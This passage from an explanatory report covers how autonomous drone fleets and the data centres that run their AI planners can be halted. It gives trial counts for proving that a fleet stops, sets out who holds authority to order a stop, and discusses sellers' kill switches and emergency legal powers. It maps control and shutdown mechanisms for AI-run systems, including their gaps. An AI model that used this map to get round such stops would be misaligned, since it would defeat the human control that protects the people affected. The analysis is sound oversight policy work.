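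Drone makers have published much shorter tests. In 2019 the parachute maker Indemnis reported passing 45 tests under ASTM F3322, the standard for drone parachutes. Forty-five successes in a row show, with 95% confidence, only that a parachute works at least about 94% of the time. The parachute may have been far more reliable than that, but 45 tests are too few to show it.

Testing a whole fleet is much more expensive because each flight counts as only one trial. The table gives the number of trials without a failure needed for 95% confidence.

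| Chance of a complete halt to be shown | Fleet trials without a failure | Drone stops in a fleet of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 2,900 |
| 99% | 299 | 29,900 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 299,500 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | 2,995,600 |

At one trial a day, showing that the stop function is 99.9% reliable would take more than eight years. The owner would probably have changed the software many times by then, and each significant change makes the earlier trials weaker evidence.

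None of these rules explicitly requires anyone to test how many drones come down when a whole fleet is ordered to stop. The range standard and the European drone classes apply to single vehicles. Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing of a weapon system, which should include the complete swarm if the Pentagon treats the swarm as the system. But testers could still concentrate on whether the swarm hits the right targets rather than whether it stops.

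A regulator could reasonably require 29 successful fleet stops along with thousands of tests of single drones and their parts. The fleet trials would expose congested radios, drones that take over stopped drones' work, and landing areas that are too small, though they would not prove 99.9% reliability. Such faults affect many drones at once, so they are more likely than a rare broken relay to appear within 29 flights. At least some trials should take place with part of the mesh disabled.

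### Who may order a stop

Different people can stop different parts of a fleet, and they may disagree.

| Who | Source of the authority | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Commander or pilot | Military orders, aviation rules or the owner's instructions | Needs a working stop path |
| Maker | Contract, and control of updates and keys | May not know what the drones are doing |
| Network owner | Control of the service | Can cut only the links it provides |
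| State | Aviation, security and emergency law | Often has to act through the owner or by force |

The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires commanders to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. Many states, including some that have not joined the protocol, accept a similar duty as customary law.

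This duty does not by itself require every autonomous weapon to have a stop function, even though a commander cannot cancel an attack without one. Armies lawfully use artillery shells, which nobody can call back. The case for a stop function or a short time limit grows stronger the longer a weapon flies, because more can change after launch. A shell lands within a minute or two, while a drone may search for hours, and a school bus can arrive in that time.

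The 1944 Chicago Convention requires civil pilotless aircraft to have a state's permission before flying over its territory. It also requires each state to ensure that such flights are controlled to prevent danger to other aircraft. An aviation authority can ban take-offs or suspend a company's approval, but these orders go to the operator, so they can't stop a drone that no longer obeys its operator. US law allows certain federal agencies to seize, disable or destroy a threatening drone, but private citizens who jam one or shoot it down may be committing a crime.

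A network owner's authority comes more from practical control than from a special safety law. SpaceX could disconnect drones in Ukraine because it ran the satellites. It had no duty to check whether the drones would land safely, and the lack of such a duty would matter much more for a delivery fleet over a city.

These powers can conflict. A maker may order the fleet to land because it has found a dangerous fault, while a commander wants the fleet to keep flying because soldiers depend on it. An owner should decide in advance whose order the drones obey. Letting any key holder stop the fleet is less attractive in combat, where a mistaken stop can lead to deaths.

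### Buyers' fear of a seller's kill switch

A government that buys foreign drones may worry that the seller, or the seller's government, could switch them off. European politicians raised this fear about the American F-35 fighter in March 2025. The Pentagon's F-35 programme office replied that the aircraft had no kill switch. But buyers still depend on the United States for software updates, spare parts and the data that helps the aircraft recognise threats. By withholding these, the United States could make the aircraft less useful over months, even without a kill switch.

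Sellers have used remote locks on other machines. In 2022 CNN reported that Russian troops had taken nearly $5 million worth of farm equipment from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine. By the time some of it reached Chechnya, someone had locked it remotely. Ukraine's supporters welcomed this, but farmers elsewhere could see that their own machines might be locked the same way.

Being able to update software can give a manufacturer a similar power even if nobody designed a kill switch. In 2025 Ruter, Oslo's public transport authority, tested an electric bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and found that Yutong could access the battery and power control system through a mobile connection. In theory, Yutong could stop the bus or make it unusable, though Ruter did not report that it had ever done so.

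Drone buyers face a risk from thieves as well as from a hostile seller. If the seller uses one master key for all its customers, a thief who steals it could ground every fleet at once, which would be 2,000 drones for twenty customers with 100 each. A separate key for each customer limits the damage, and a key held only by the buyer also prevents the seller from using it.

Buyers can demand control of the keys, a way to delay updates, and permission to inspect the source code. None of these fully rules out a hidden command, particularly in a complicated chip. A buyer can also test whether the fleet flies normally with all connections to the seller's servers blocked. This would reveal an open dependence on the seller, but not a hidden command triggered by a radio signal.

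Removing the seller's control entirely also has a drawback, because a supplier that objects to an unlawful attack or discovers a fault the buyer is hiding could then do nothing about drones it has already delivered. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon relies partly on the company's ability to withdraw its cloud models. A safety advocate might want a cautious supplier to have remote control, but a foreign general would see that control as a weakness an enemy could exploit.

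### Legal powers over data centres

Governments have emergency powers that could apply to a data centre, but many were written for other problems. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 lets ministers make regulations in an emergency, including rules that prohibit activities or take control of property. The regulations lapse after 30 days unless ministers renew them. Ministers would have to show that the emergency was serious and urgent enough and that existing law might not be enough to deal with it.

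As introduced in November 2025, the British government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would bring most data centres with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt under cyber security regulation. It would also allow ministers to give regulated organisations directions when national security required it. The bill is mainly meant to keep essential services running, so a minister who used this power to order a data centre to shut down would be using it for nearly the opposite purpose.

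In the United States, section 706 of the Communications Act lets the president close facilities for wire communication during a war or the threat of one. Congress wrote it for telephones and telegraphs, and lawyers have long disputed how far it covers the internet. It is even less clear whether it would cover a data centre that performs calculations for a fleet but carries no messages for the public. The office of Representative Ted Lieu published a call for an AI kill switch in 2026, so at least some lawmakers do not think present powers are enough.

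Texas has a more concrete rule, though it concerns the electricity grid and not AI. A 2025 law requires large new electricity users, including data centres that draw at least 75 megawatts, to have equipment that allows remote disconnection when the grid is short of power. This shows that lawmakers can require a physical switch before a data centre opens. But the switch might not stop the computers, because the centre's generators may start when the grid supply stops.

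Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose AI model restrict, withdraw or recall it. This could end a cloud service that a civil fleet depended on, but it would not erase copies of the model that people had already downloaded.

A government also has jurisdiction mainly over buildings and companies within its reach. If a planner runs in London, Virginia and Singapore, the British government can order the London site closed and might be able toput pressure on a company with British staff, but it cannot send police to the other two sites. To stop all three at once, officials would need agreements with the other governments or with the operator before the emergency. They would also need a named person with the authority to give the order at night, because a fleet of quadcopters can complete its flight before a committee can meet.
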